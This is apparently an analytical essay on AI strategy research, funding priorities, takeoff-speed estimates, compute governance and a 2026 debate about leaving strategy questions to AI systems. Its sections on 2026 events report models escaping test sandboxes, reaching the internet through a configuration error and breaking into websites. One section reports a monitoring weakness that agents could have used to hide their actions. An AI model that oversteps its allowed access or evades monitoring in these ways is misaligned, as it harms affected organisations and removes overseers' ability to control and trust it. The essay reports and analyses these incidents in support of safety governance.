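The main objection to moving money from research to advocacy is the risk of promoting a harmful policy. Suppose a bill has a 60% chance of doing 100 units of good if it passes and a 40% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Passing it is worth 20 units on average, so a campaign that makes it five percentage points more likely to pass is worth 1 unit. If researchers first found out whether the bill was good, the campaign would go ahead only in the good case, and the research and campaign together would be worth 60% × 5% × 100 = 3 units. The research therefore adds 2 units, twice what the campaign was worth alone, though it would add nothing without a campaign.

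If a bill is 95% likely to be good, campaigning for it right away has an expected value of 4.5 units, and first researching whether it is good raises this only to 4.75. If the research takes a year and the chance to pass the bill disappears during that time, waiting is a bad mistake.

So the dispute depends largely on which kind of bill the dozen unused proposals resemble. Whistleblower protections and pre-release tests for dangerous capabilities are probably closer to the second kind. Experts surveyed by GovAI almost unanimously supported the tests, and it is hard to think of a plausible future in which they make a catastrophe much more likely. A centralised national AI project is much closer to the first kind, because Aschenbrenner recommends something like it and MIRI's team considers it unacceptably dangerous. Flynn's advice to wait made more sense when most proposals were of the first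 kind.

Researchers also reply that governments might suddenly become much more worried about AI and spend only a few weeks or months deciding what to do. Nobody can design a good plan in that time, so research that has no audience today could matter a great deal then. This mainly supports research that produces something a legislator could use at short notice. The campaigner wanted much the same from researchers, and advised them to write actual policy documents. MIRI's questions about emergency plans belong to this kind of research, and so does turning one of its answers into a draft law, though few people on either side of the dispute seemed to be doing that drafting.

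The study of voluntary standards that Barnard wanted is also hard to classify as either research or advocacy. It is academic work that involves a regression, but an advocate choosing between a voluntary code and a binding law needs the result more than another researcher does.

### What funders have asked for since

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in late 2025. In 2026, its page *Navigating Transformative AI* described a fund that had made over 570 grants, with Muehlhauser as one of its managing directors. The fund supports technical safety research, governance and policy work, training for people entering the field, and new projects that would be especially valuable if transformative AI arrives soon. The page has no separate heading for advocacy, although policy work could include it, and gives no scoring criteria.

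Some calls for proposals ask for work that falls between research and advocacy. Catherine Brewer, promoting a call for better tests of AI capabilities, suggested a project on "red lines" for hacking ability. Plenty of tests existed by then, but people hadn't agreed on which score would be alarming or how to respond to it. She wanted someone to broker an agreement among people from industry, and perhaps governments, and publish it. She thought this person would need to be senior enough to get replies to emails but wouldn't have to be a cybersecurity expert.

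Coefficient Giving has also started looking for people to found new organisations, under the name Project Tailwind. Its grantmakers have published a list of high-priority projects, but they expect the best founders to have strong views of their own about how to reduce AI risk, and want to hear those views rather than just assign projects from the list.

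## How the 2022 and 2023 questions have fared since

Funders who publish lists of projects have reason to check what became of earlier ones. Karnofsky's *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* is a good list to check because, for each question, he named a decision that the answer would change, and nearly five years have passed. In the table, "largely answered" means most informed people would now give roughly the same answer, "partly answered" means people know noticeably more than in 2022, and "changed shape" means people now face a different version of the decision. These ratings are judgement calls, and a reasonable person could move several by a step.

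| Question | Mark | Evidence | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hard will alignment be? | Open | AI systems have broken their developers' rules, but people disagree about what that means for stronger systems | Events |
| Which experimental results would change people's minds? | Partly answered | Sceptics named a demonstration that would move them, though it would close only about 5% of the gap | Research |
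| Which clearly defined research would help with the hardest parts? | Partly answered | Newcomers can now join well-defined work on testing AI systems, but it may not address the hardest parts | Research |
| What result would deserve a $1 billion prize? | Open | No agreed result to reward | Neither |
| How do the long-run outcomes compare? | Open | No set of values that people with different ethics accept | Neither |
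| How do the medium-run outcomes compare? | Changed shape | People now argue less about who should get there first and more about how fast anyone should go | Both |
| What would a realistic best case look like? | Open | Companies have published principles but not the steps | Neither |
| What should a company do when it is close? | Partly answered | Two leading companies have slowed down on their own, with no agreement between them | Mostly events |
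| Which early uses will matter enormously? | Largely answered | Coding and cyber operations | Events |
| Will takeoff be fast or slow? | Partly answered | Estimates of how strongly AI speeds up its own development | Both |
| How should longtermist funders invest? | Partly answered | FTX's collapse, and large swings in the price of AI shares | Events |

Events have answered one part of the investment question and complicated another. Karnofsky had suggested holding shares that would rise if AI advanced quickly. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic reached $2 trillion in value on its first day on the stock market, 19 November 2026, so a funder with early shares would have done extremely well. By the end of the month the company was worth about $1.3 trillion. A funder that holds mostly AI shares also loses money if AI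 companies slow down for safety, possibly just when it wants to fund more safety research.

People learned more about the answers to these questions from events than from research. Karnofsky had expected the situation to become clearer as transformative AI got closer, but he wanted answers early enough for people to prepare. Learning which uses of AI matter most by watching them arrive is much less useful than knowing three years in advance.

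### Takeoff speed

Karnofsky's fastest scenario was a jump from weak AI to a takeover within weeks. That can't happen in quite the same way now because today's systems are far from weak, but a sudden jump from the present level is still possible. Whether AI will speed up its own development is still an open question.

Researchers often measure progress by METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Another common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that both have flaws. On the ECI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Progress on the time horizon is harder to summarise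 because it depends so much on the type of task. Recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they still fail most complex debugging problems.

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, tried to work out when progress would become self-sustaining. By this they mean that it would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps people find better algorithms. Whether this loop is strong enough depends on three quantities:

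return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Each is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing grows when another grows by 1%. For the return to research, Cunningham and colleagues divided the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They estimated that efficiency and effort both triple every year, which gives 1. To estimate the effect of algorithms on capability, they compared models' ECI scores with the computing power used to train them, and got about 6.5. The remaining quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

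Nobody has measured this properly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Studies from early 2025 didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive at all. By 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Spread over the 16 points between the two models, that comes to

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9% per point

which is below the threshold. To reach 15% per point, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, which would bring the estimate down to between 2% and 4%.

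The threshold is just as uncertain, though. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve at the frontier range from about 2.5 to 10 times a year, depending partly on which stages of training they include. Research effort may also be growing faster than before, because companies now use much more AI for research. The first row of the table uses Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions, and the others show the results if either growth rate is ten times a year.

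| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 10 times | 32% |
| 10 times | 10 times | 15% |

With the assumptions in the second row, 9% would already be enough. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the latest rate would be 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is getting stronger, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

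They also give reasons why it might not happen. Researchers may need more computing power for experiments, AI systems may run out of good data, or easy improvements may become scarce. AI could also get much better at improving code but not at other work. That matters for Karnofsky's question because he defined a fast takeoff partly by economic growth. In a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. AI companies could therefore be in a fast takeoff, as measured by tests of AI research, while the wider economy hardly changed.

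Watching for faster progress may not be enough to tell whether AI self-improvement has become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which self-amplification can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate, and in which progress can be rapid without it. If companies share their improvements, the industry as a whole can cross the threshold for self-amplification even if no single company has, so a company that measured only its own research could miss the change.

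The evidence modestly favours funding work on the leading developers over work on institutions in general. Forecasters had been less sure that progress would be so fast. In August 2025 the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective computing would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

### Coding and hacking came first

Karnofsky's examples of possible early uses were chemical modelling, persuasion, and law enforcement and the military. He didn't mention coding or hacking, though the law enforcement and military example might just about cover cyberattacks. Knowing the early uses in advance would have been useful, because coding and hacking both affect several of his other questions.

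Coding affects takeoff speed because it is a large part of AI research. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That figure exaggerates the benefit, because more code isn't the same as more progress, and even the company's own staff reported only about half that gain in productivity. Still, AI has probably changed no other job so much so quickly.

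An AI system's hacking skills affect whether developers can contain it during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI later told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The same skills help defenders. Agents that OpenAI had try to escape from their test environments found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use. Programmers had fixed the underlying error in February without realising it was a security problem, but they hadn't yet released a new version.

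Other uses may matter as much. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that unreleased Claude models helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, the mathematics behind two major security standards. So a researcher could still usefully ask which use comes next, and would have more evidence than in 2022. Karnofsky recommended talking to people who knew both AI and a particular industry. That seems right, because people in computer security were probably better placed than philosophers to see what a good coding system could do.

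### The deployment problem in practice

No company has said that it faces the choice Karnofsky imagined, in which it is months from having a transformative system but at least a year from being confident that the system is aligned. But in 2026, two of the leading companies had to decide whether to slow down without knowing what their rivals would do.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The company cut off internet access, fixed flaws its own agents had found, and resumed training on 1 October.

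Anthropic slowed down without an incident prompting it. On 30 November it announced that it would start training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, and would move staff to safety work in the meantime. Scripps News reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, but other accounts mention only the training delay.

Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thought that even this short wait could limit the recursive part of AI improving itself. How much it does depends on how quickly one model leads to the next. If a company takes *T* days to get from using one model to finishing the next, and waits *d* days before using it, progress slows by at most

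*d* / (*T* + *d*)

With a 14-day wait, that is about 7% if each step takes six months, but 50% if each takes two weeks. The rule would therefore matter little at a normal pace but a lot in a very fast takeoff. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

These decisions partly answer Karnofsky's question. They show that a leading company will sometimes accept a delay of several weeks, even when it says the delay weakens its position against competitors. But his imaginary company needed a year, and nothing in 2026 shows that a company would wait that long on its own. Anthropic's February rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to have in place as its systems improve, suggests that a company wouldn't. In the old version, Anthropic promised to pause development if the safeguards weren't adequate.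 Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped that promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

One reasonable argument for this change is that waiting does little good if a less careful rival builds the same system in the meantime. But the change also means that the company is least bound to stop when the race is closest. The new policy relies more on a roadmap of safety goals with dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal of developing a method that finds ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as hundreds of outside testers would. Anthropic met this goal in October, ahead of its January 2027 target. Dated goals make it easier for outsiders to notice if the company falls behind, but they don't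 commit it to any particular response. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic also planned to write a policy on the pace of development, so it decided on its November delay before it had a general rule for such decisions.

Both companies have also sought help from their rivals or from governments. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about arranging a voluntary pause with other developers. In November OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that they have enough safeguards before crossing each one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, instead proposed laws, with mandatory risk assessments,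 outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and limits on speed.

Earlier research had covered part of this. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett listed in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), is about how tests of AI systems could trigger a joint pause by several developers. In GovAI's 2023 survey, experts gave only moderate support to treating internal use like public release. Amodei now wants the law to cover internal use, and incidents during testing are a good reason to agree with him. But neither company's plan includes a tested way to handle a developer that refuses to take part.

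Critics also question whether a careful company improves the race at all. Amodei argues that Anthropic pulls its competitors towards safer practices, especially when it is in the lead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, which is a bad trade if even its own safety practices are inadequate. This is Karnofsky's question about which companies to help, and as he expected, the answer depends on how hard alignment is.

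### What the incidents show about alignment

Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all described cases since July 2026 in which models under test did things their developers hadn't planned or had forbidden. Some connected to the internet and broke into websites, so far without serious consequences. These cases show at least that current methods don't reliably get AI systems to do what their designers intend. They don't show how much harder that would be with much stronger systems, which was Karnofsky's question.

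Suppose somebody thought before July that alignment was equally likely to be hard or fairly easy. If alignment is hard, they would have expected incidents like these with 90% probability. If it is easy, they might still have expected them with 60% probability, since companies in a hurry make mistakes either way. The chance that alignment is hard then rises from 50% to

(50% × 90%) / (50% × 90% + 50% × 60%) = 60%

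Someone who thought such incidents were only 20% likely if alignment was easy would end up at 82%. So the two people could agree about what happened and still draw quite different conclusions. Researchers could narrow this gap by asking people in advance what they would expect to see if alignment were easy, which few people have written down.

Some of these incidents are also failures of containment. In September a configuration error gave OpenAI's model a way onto the internet, and the model used it. Fixing the error would prevent a repeat, but it wouldn't make the model less likely to look for another way out. That tendency should matter more to someone judging how difficult alignment is, though someone responsible for security next week may care more about the error.

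It is hard to judge how often the agents misbehave from the number of incidents without knowing how many tasks they did. A hundred affected organisations would suggest a high rate if the agents had done a thousand tasks, and a very low one if they had done a billion. OpenAI also started looking much harder for incidents after July, which probably explains some of the increase in reports.

However, METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. This doesn't mean that any agent did so, but it makes the lack of recorded misbehaviour weaker evidence that none took place.

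In a controlled study of alignment, a researcher can give a model the same tempting situation a thousand times and count how often it breaks the rules. This produces a rate, which incident reports alone can't provide. But the situation is artificial, and a model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would in ordinary work. The most useful evidence would probably combine controlled studies with incident reports, for example by checking whether models that do badly in the studies also cause more incidents in use.

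The companies' statements don't settle the question either. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, but thezvi objects that he asserts this more than he argues for it. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports a slightly different worry from OpenAI, that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. If so, solving alignment as Karnofsky described it would still leave the problem of supervising the result.

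The accidents of 2026 fell far below Carlsmith's threshold of $1 trillion in damage, and companies responded to them with pauses and new safeguards. This is mildly good news about the later steps of his argument, even if the incidents are bad news about alignment.

### Compute governance, from a list to the law

Compute governance, the use of computing power as a point of control over AI, is probably the best support for the claim that a list of questions can affect policy. Lennart Heim wrote one of the forum posts that linked to the computing ideas on the 2021 list from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). He then joined GovAI on a three-month fellowship, became a visiting scholar, and later took a staff research job. According to GovAI, he became a leading figure in the field within two years, and then left to run a technical governance programme at the research organisation RAND.

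Over about the same period, the questions got narrower. Heim and Konstantin Pilz surveyed the data centre industry, which anyone proposing to regulate it would need to understand. Heim and Janet Egan then proposed that cloud companies should check who their largest customers are, much as banks must to prevent money laundering. In a submission to the US government, they also examined how renting advanced chips affected export controls, since a Chinese company that can't buy the chips might rent them from a data centre elsewhere. This is a good example of a question one or two people can answer in a way that an official can use.

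Governments have since adopted or proposed rules for large AI models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when they train large AI models. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, unless the developer can show that these duties aren't needed. Biden's order is no longer in force, but other laws still take the same general approach.

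The basic idea of rules on identifying cloud customers can't have come from the list by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) or from Egan and Heim's paper. A presidential order of January 2021, signed in the last days of Trump's first term in response to foreign hackers, already told the Commerce Department to write such rules. It came before GovAI's list and more than two years before the paper. Researchers may have contributed the argument for using the rules to oversee advanced AI. GovAI links to the order to support its statement that the US government was "exploring" the measures in its papers. It also claims, less cautiously, that Heim's work shaped policy in the United States and Britain.

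Stronger evidence of influence would be an early draft of a rule that changed after a researcher's memo, or several officials independently citing the same paper as their reason for a decision. GovAI's annual report is weaker evidence because it also asks for donations. It does show that officials asked GovAI for advice, and that GovAI commented on export controls and lent staff to the British government, which makes some influence likely. But chip makers, security agencies and other researchers were advising the same people.

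The 2021 list helped identify a subject early, and several people were already experts in it when governments suddenly needed them. Researchers who prepare for a sudden burst of interest hope for this outcome. But this was the most successful of the list's 18 ideas, so a funder shouldn't expect the typical idea to do nearly as well.

### Who can check the answers now

Published work is no longer enough to answer several of Karnofsky's questions, because AI companies hold the evidence. Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would need to estimate the strength of the feedback loop. They found no public figures for how much companies spend on running AI systems for their own research. Even data on the computing power used to train models has become scarce since 2024.

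Companies sometimes release figures that outsiders can't interpret. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing going to AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, an outsider can't tell whether it grew from 0.01% to 1%, which would still be minor, or from 0.5% to 50%. These two possibilities would have very different effects on the estimate of takeoff speed.

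Independent researchers can still use public information to estimate spending from financial filings, compare capability scores with training compute, and show which unknown numbers would change a conclusion, as the table of thresholds does. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheap survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling only the researchers would help very little, adding AI researchers may not help much either. The survey needs managers willing to answer, but not access to secret systems.

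OpenAI's proposed thresholds give outsiders another well-defined problem. The company wants to base them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text and is roughly the number of equally likely options it is choosing between. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the measure is hard to compare between companies. One reason is that companies divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 500 bits. If one company divides it into 200 pieces, its model has a perplexity of

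2^(500/200) ≈ 5.7

and if the other divides it into 250 pieces, its model has a perplexity of 2^(500/250) = 4. The second looks better, though neither is. Measuring the error per character instead would remove this particular problem. It wouldn't solve another one that Pachocki concedes, which is that perplexity misses improvements from having a model reason step by step. A computer scientist could study how far a company might improve its model's reasoning without crossing a threshold.

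The numbers also come from OpenAI's own code, so outsiders can't check them, and its proposal doesn't name anyone who would. Independent evaluators help most here. METR and Redwood could find weaknesses in OpenAI's systems because the company gave them access, and Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. But evaluators with enough access to find a problem can't always confirm that it has been fixed. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness affecting its products' safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings in October.

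Disclosure laws can give the public some of the same information without relying on an invitation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report dangers. Outside researchers can compare the promises in companies' published plans and check them against later events. But the law doesn't require companies to publish the spending and productivity figures that Cunningham and colleagues asked for. Amodei's proposal would go further by letting public agencies or licensed testers examine models and block their training or release.

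Lack of access to company data is a weaker explanation for why neither research nor events have answered the remaining questions. Researchers don't need secret data to compare a permanent dictatorship with a world run by misaligned AI, or to write down the steps from aligned AI to a good future. Karnofsky observed in 2022 that AI companies wanted to do the right thing with such systems but had very little to say about what that was. OpenAI's November essay makes a start by proposing that people stay in control and that society decide how far AI may surpass them. It doesn't explain how society would decide, which a political philosopher outside the company could work on as easily as anyone inside it.

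## Which questions to leave to AI systems: the debate of 2026

In February 2026, Vaintrob, Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt argued in *Which questions can't we punt?* that people should punt (postpone) many questions about AI strategy, because AI systems will eventually do much of the work. They called this a "just-in-time" approach. Lizka Vaintrob works at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

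### The argument for waiting

The case for leaving some questions to AI systems starts from the premise that there are more open strategy questions than people have time for. This is easy to accept, since MIRI's team alone listed about 400. The second premise is a prediction that AI, together with growing public attention, will at some point give humanity far more capacity for strategy research. Work done in 2026 may then turn out to have added very little, because others could redo it quickly and better. The exceptions are work that people used before that point and work that made the AI help arrive sooner or improved it. On this view, researchers should first study the decisions people have to make before the help arrives, even if some later questions matter more in the end.

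The argument also assumes that AI progress is fairly continuous, so that small transformations usually come before large ones. If so, the people who deal with superintelligence will already have weaker AI systems to advise them, and will see their situation more clearly than anyone can today. In a very sudden takeoff, superintelligence could arrive before anybody had used AI for much strategy work, and in that case postponing the later questions would have been a mistake.

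Vaintrob and colleagues contrast their approach with three common attitudes. Some people think the strategy is mostly settled and only the implementation remains, which is close to the view of the campaigner who wanted funders to move money to advocacy. Others start with whatever will matter most in the very long run, and still others follow their curiosity, as Dafoe had advised. The three researchers see value in each attitude but think more people should ask what humans need to understand in the next few years.

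### A cut-off about five years away

They define the early period as ending a month or two after the world's capacity for strategy research reaches 100 times its present level. They guess this will take about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. Counting from the date of the post, that means early 2031, with a range of August 2027 to early 2041.

The extra month or two gives the new capacity time to produce results. At 100 times the present rate, one month produces about as much research as eight years do now. Muehlhauser had said that he learned most from projects that took one to five years. If the central guess is right, someone who began a five-year report in February 2026 would finish just as AI systems became able to do the same work in under three weeks.

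Vaintrob and colleagues acknowledge that their guess is rough. The cut-off also depends on when AI gets good at strategy, which may not be when it gets good at other things. If it gets good at strategy later, it may have already transformed science, the economy or warfare, and people will have had to make many more decisions without its advice. Somebody who expects this should study more questions now, because more of them fall before the cut-off.

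### What to study first

The post groups its priorities into five clusters.

| Cluster | A question from it |
|---|---|
| Understanding the early period | Will a few companies control AI, or will much of the activity move to products built on their models? |
| Preparing for early challenges | Which of society's checks and balances will stop working as AI takes on a larger role? |
| Looking ahead | Which early actions will be hard to reverse? |
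| Exploring the levers people have | Which uses of AI should people try to speed up or slow down? |
| Clarifying foundational questions | What kind of thing is a system made up of several AI systems, or of AI systems and people? |

The question about checks and balances is one that can't wait, because people would otherwise find out which checks had failed only after losing them. For instance, a minister who gives an illegal order usually needs officials to carry it out, and some of them may refuse or tell a journalist. If AI systems do the officials' work, that check could disappear without anyone changing the law. A single researcher could take one ministry and list every step where someone can now stop an order by refusing.

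Vaintrob and colleagues set a limit, or "foresight horizon", for the cluster on looking ahead. They suggest considering what might happen from the end of the early period until the world economy has grown a hundredfold. Hundredfold growth would take about 156 years at 3% a year, but less than seven if the economy doubled every year. They are sceptical of reasoning backwards from a much later future, because there are so many possible paths between it and the present.

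Vaintrob and colleagues argue for putting foundational questions first, although few of them bear directly on a decision. Their reason is that AI may learn to do strategy research with existing concepts before it can invent good new ones, in which case better concepts would make much of the later AI work more useful. This resembles Flynn's case for disentanglement, except that AI systems instead of junior researchers would do the work that follows. One commenter doubted that foundational work was worth it, because it is the slowest to do and the hardest to evaluate.

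The clusters contain 28 questions. Several are enormous, such as how AI will develop technically. Sorting the questions by when people need the answers removes many from the list, but it doesn't make the rest small enough for one person to answer.

### What to postpone

For subjects that mostly concern the later stages, the post reverses the burden of proof, so a researcher should assume that a question can wait unless there is a specific reason to think it is timely. It isn't enough to show that a subject is important and that few people work on it, which was much of Finnveden's case for his neglected topics.

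One example is how to design legal systems that would let people live alongside superintelligent AI agents. Vaintrob and colleagues would postpone most of this work because nobody knows whether the same kinds of law will matter once such agents exist, and later researchers will have better information and help from AI. They would still study rules for weaker AI systems, as well as what functions legal systems serve now and which other institutions might serve them.

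Another is space governance, including how to divide up galaxies and enforce the division. They expect people to settle such matters only after the early period, with much better advice, but would allow a little work on concepts and on what might happen in the middle of the transition.

They make some general exceptions. It is often useful to ask whether an issue will come up early, even if most of the questions about it can wait. Researchers should also usually spend a little time getting a first answer to a postponed question, in case they were wrong to postpone it.

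The argument about timing leaves out one reason for not handing over a question. Hadshar's earlier *What would adults in the room know about AI risk?*, written in response to a retreat session that Vaintrob ran, separates questions that AI systems can answer well and safely from questions that humans ought to answer themselves. How to weigh a permanent dictatorship against a world run by misaligned AI may be a question for humans. Even if an AI system gave an excellent answer, people might reasonably want to make that choice themselves. They could still make it later, with AI systems explaining the considerations.

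### A discount or a filter

The main reply came from the philosopher Toby Ord, in the comments. Ord accepted that the argument works if we know which topics will get more than 100 times as much work before anyone needs the results. But we don't know this. Suppose there is a chance *p* that 100 times as much work will be done on a question in time, and otherwise no appreciable extra work will be done. The value of working on it now is then its ordinary value multiplied by roughly

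(1 − *p*) + *p*/100

The work keeps its full value if the help doesn't come, and about 1% of it if it does. The table's last column shows how much more valuable a late question must be than an early one, before the discount, to be equally worth working on.

| Chance that AI does the work in time | Value of working now is multiplied by | How much more valuable the late question must be |
|---|---|---|
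| 0% | 1 | Equal |
| 50% | 0.51 | 2 times |
| 75% | 0.26 | 3.9 times |
| 90% | 0.11 | 9.2 times |
| 99% | 0.02 | 50 times |

Ord pointed out that topics differ a lot in how much a given person can contribute to them. It isn't rare for somebody's best topic in one category to be more than twice as valuable as their best in another. So a 50% chance that AI systems will help later often doesn't change what that person works on. Timing lowers the value of late questions, sometimes a great deal, but it doesn't rule them out.

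He wasn't sure how much the all-or-nothing assumption mattered. The formula can be extended to check. If there is a one-in-three chance each of no extra work, ten times as much and 100 times as much, the multiplier is about

(1 + 0.1 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.37

Almost all of this comes from the case in which AI gives no help. Whether AI eventually does ten or a thousand times as much work on a question therefore matters little compared with the chance that it does none in time.

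Ord also worked out what this means for the field as a whole. Suppose the value of research on a question grows with the logarithm of the work people have put in, so that each doubling of the work is worth the same amount. Extra work is then worth half as much after 200 days as after 100. Funders do best when an extra day is worth the same on every question, which happens when

importance × (1 − *p*) / total work

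is equal for all of them (leaving out the small *p*/100 term). A late question with a 50% chance of later help should therefore get half as much work as an equally important early one, and a late question with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much. With twelve researchers and one question of each kind, eight would work on the early question and four on the late one in the first case, and about eleven and one in the second. If the late question in the first case were twice as important, they would split evenly.

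The post had allowed for some early work on postponed questions as a precaution. On these assumptions, researchers should do a fair amount of that work, particularly on questions that are very important or unusually easy to make progress on.

### Whether the help will come

Owen Cotton-Barratt agreed with the arithmetic, but thought that "discount" was a misleading way to describe it. Work on a late question matters mainly if the AI help doesn't arrive, so a researcher should picture that situation specifically and ask how much the work would achieve there. If *L* is how much the work would achieve in that situation compared with the ordinary estimate, the multiplier becomes

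(1 − *p*) × *L* + *p*/100

With *p* at 90%, an *L* of 3 gives 0.31, but an *L* of 0.2 gives only 0.03. Cotton-Barratt expected a future without timely AI help to go considerably worse, but he was unsure whether that made human work there more or less effective. Ord accepted this approach as technically correct. It is also useful in practice, because someone studying a late question can assume that no AI adviser will be around to fix the work.

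They disagreed more about how high *p* can reasonably be. Ord found it hard to be more than 90% confident that a large amount of AI analysis would happen before an issue became critical, for three reasons. Outsiders might not have access to the best tools. People might need the answer earlier than expected, because ideas take time to spread. AI might also get much better at engineering well before it gets much better at conceptual or philosophical work.

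Cotton-Barratt thought a confidence above 90% was often reasonable. He suggested that someone living before the industrial revolution could have predicted that people would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the moon. That prediction would have been right, and governments agreed on a treaty about outer space in 1967, two years before the first landing. But they had decades of warning from the development of rockets, whereas in a fast transition the equivalent gap might be a few months.

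Ord's point about access already has some support. In 2026, a team from Princeton and elsewhere tested whether AI can do research, but it couldn't properly test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited what Fable 5 could do on frontier AI research. Strategy researchers might not face the same restriction, but the case shows that a company can have a very capable system while outsiders have to use a weaker one.

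Researchers could also work on raising *p* itself. This would help with every late question, so it could be worth more than work on any single one. After reading the post, one commenter wondered whether Forethought should do strategy at all, or just try very hard to make the handover to AI go well. However, the same commenter suggested that doing a lot of strategy might be the best way to prepare for the handover, for instance by producing examples that AI systems could learn from.

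### Work that can't start late

AI systems may be able to answer a question in an afternoon, but people may then need years to act on the answer. A commenter pointed out that strategy is almost entirely thinking, whereas other preparation has delays that extra thinking can't remove. The commenter's main example was monitoring for new diseases and building defences against them, and forming a political coalition may be another.

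Suppose a country will need a disease-monitoring network by 2032 and building it takes four years. The government has to choose a design by 2028. If AI becomes good at strategy in 2030, its advice on the design will come two years too late. The deadline for answering a question is therefore the date when people have to start preparing. The just-in-time approach can accommodate this, but a researcher who sorts questions only by when the danger arrives will postpone too many.

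Uncertainty about timing strengthens the objection. In an interview with Robert Wiblin posted in August 2026, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, though he couldn't rule it out within nine months. He argued that governments should prepare for an early arrival and also start on treaties, institutions and technical approaches that might take many years. A plan that makes sense only if transformative AI arrives within five years would leave out much of the work that could be useful if it takes twelve.

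Norms can also be hard to change once people have settled on them. Vaintrob and colleagues would postpone detailed questions about AI welfare, such as how companies should respond to an AI system's reports about its own condition. A commenter agreed about those questions but thought other work on AI welfare was much better suited to being done now, because companies and the public might settle on bad norms early, or on good ones that are easy to adopt if somebody proposed them. The post already accepts work on provisional measures and on decisions that will be hard to reverse, so the disagreement is mostly about how much AI welfare work falls into those two categories.

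The commenter also argued that working on a question teaches people what a good answer looks like, just as it is easier to hire for a job you know how to do. A funder who had never tried to compare long-run outcomes might accept the first fluent report an AI system produced. This seems a strong reason to do at least some work on late questions, because people will have to judge the AI's answers even if they don't write them.

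### When a program can score the answer

Two studies from 2026 show that whether to leave a question to an AI system depends heavily on whether anyone can check the work. Both mainly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but reached very different conclusions.

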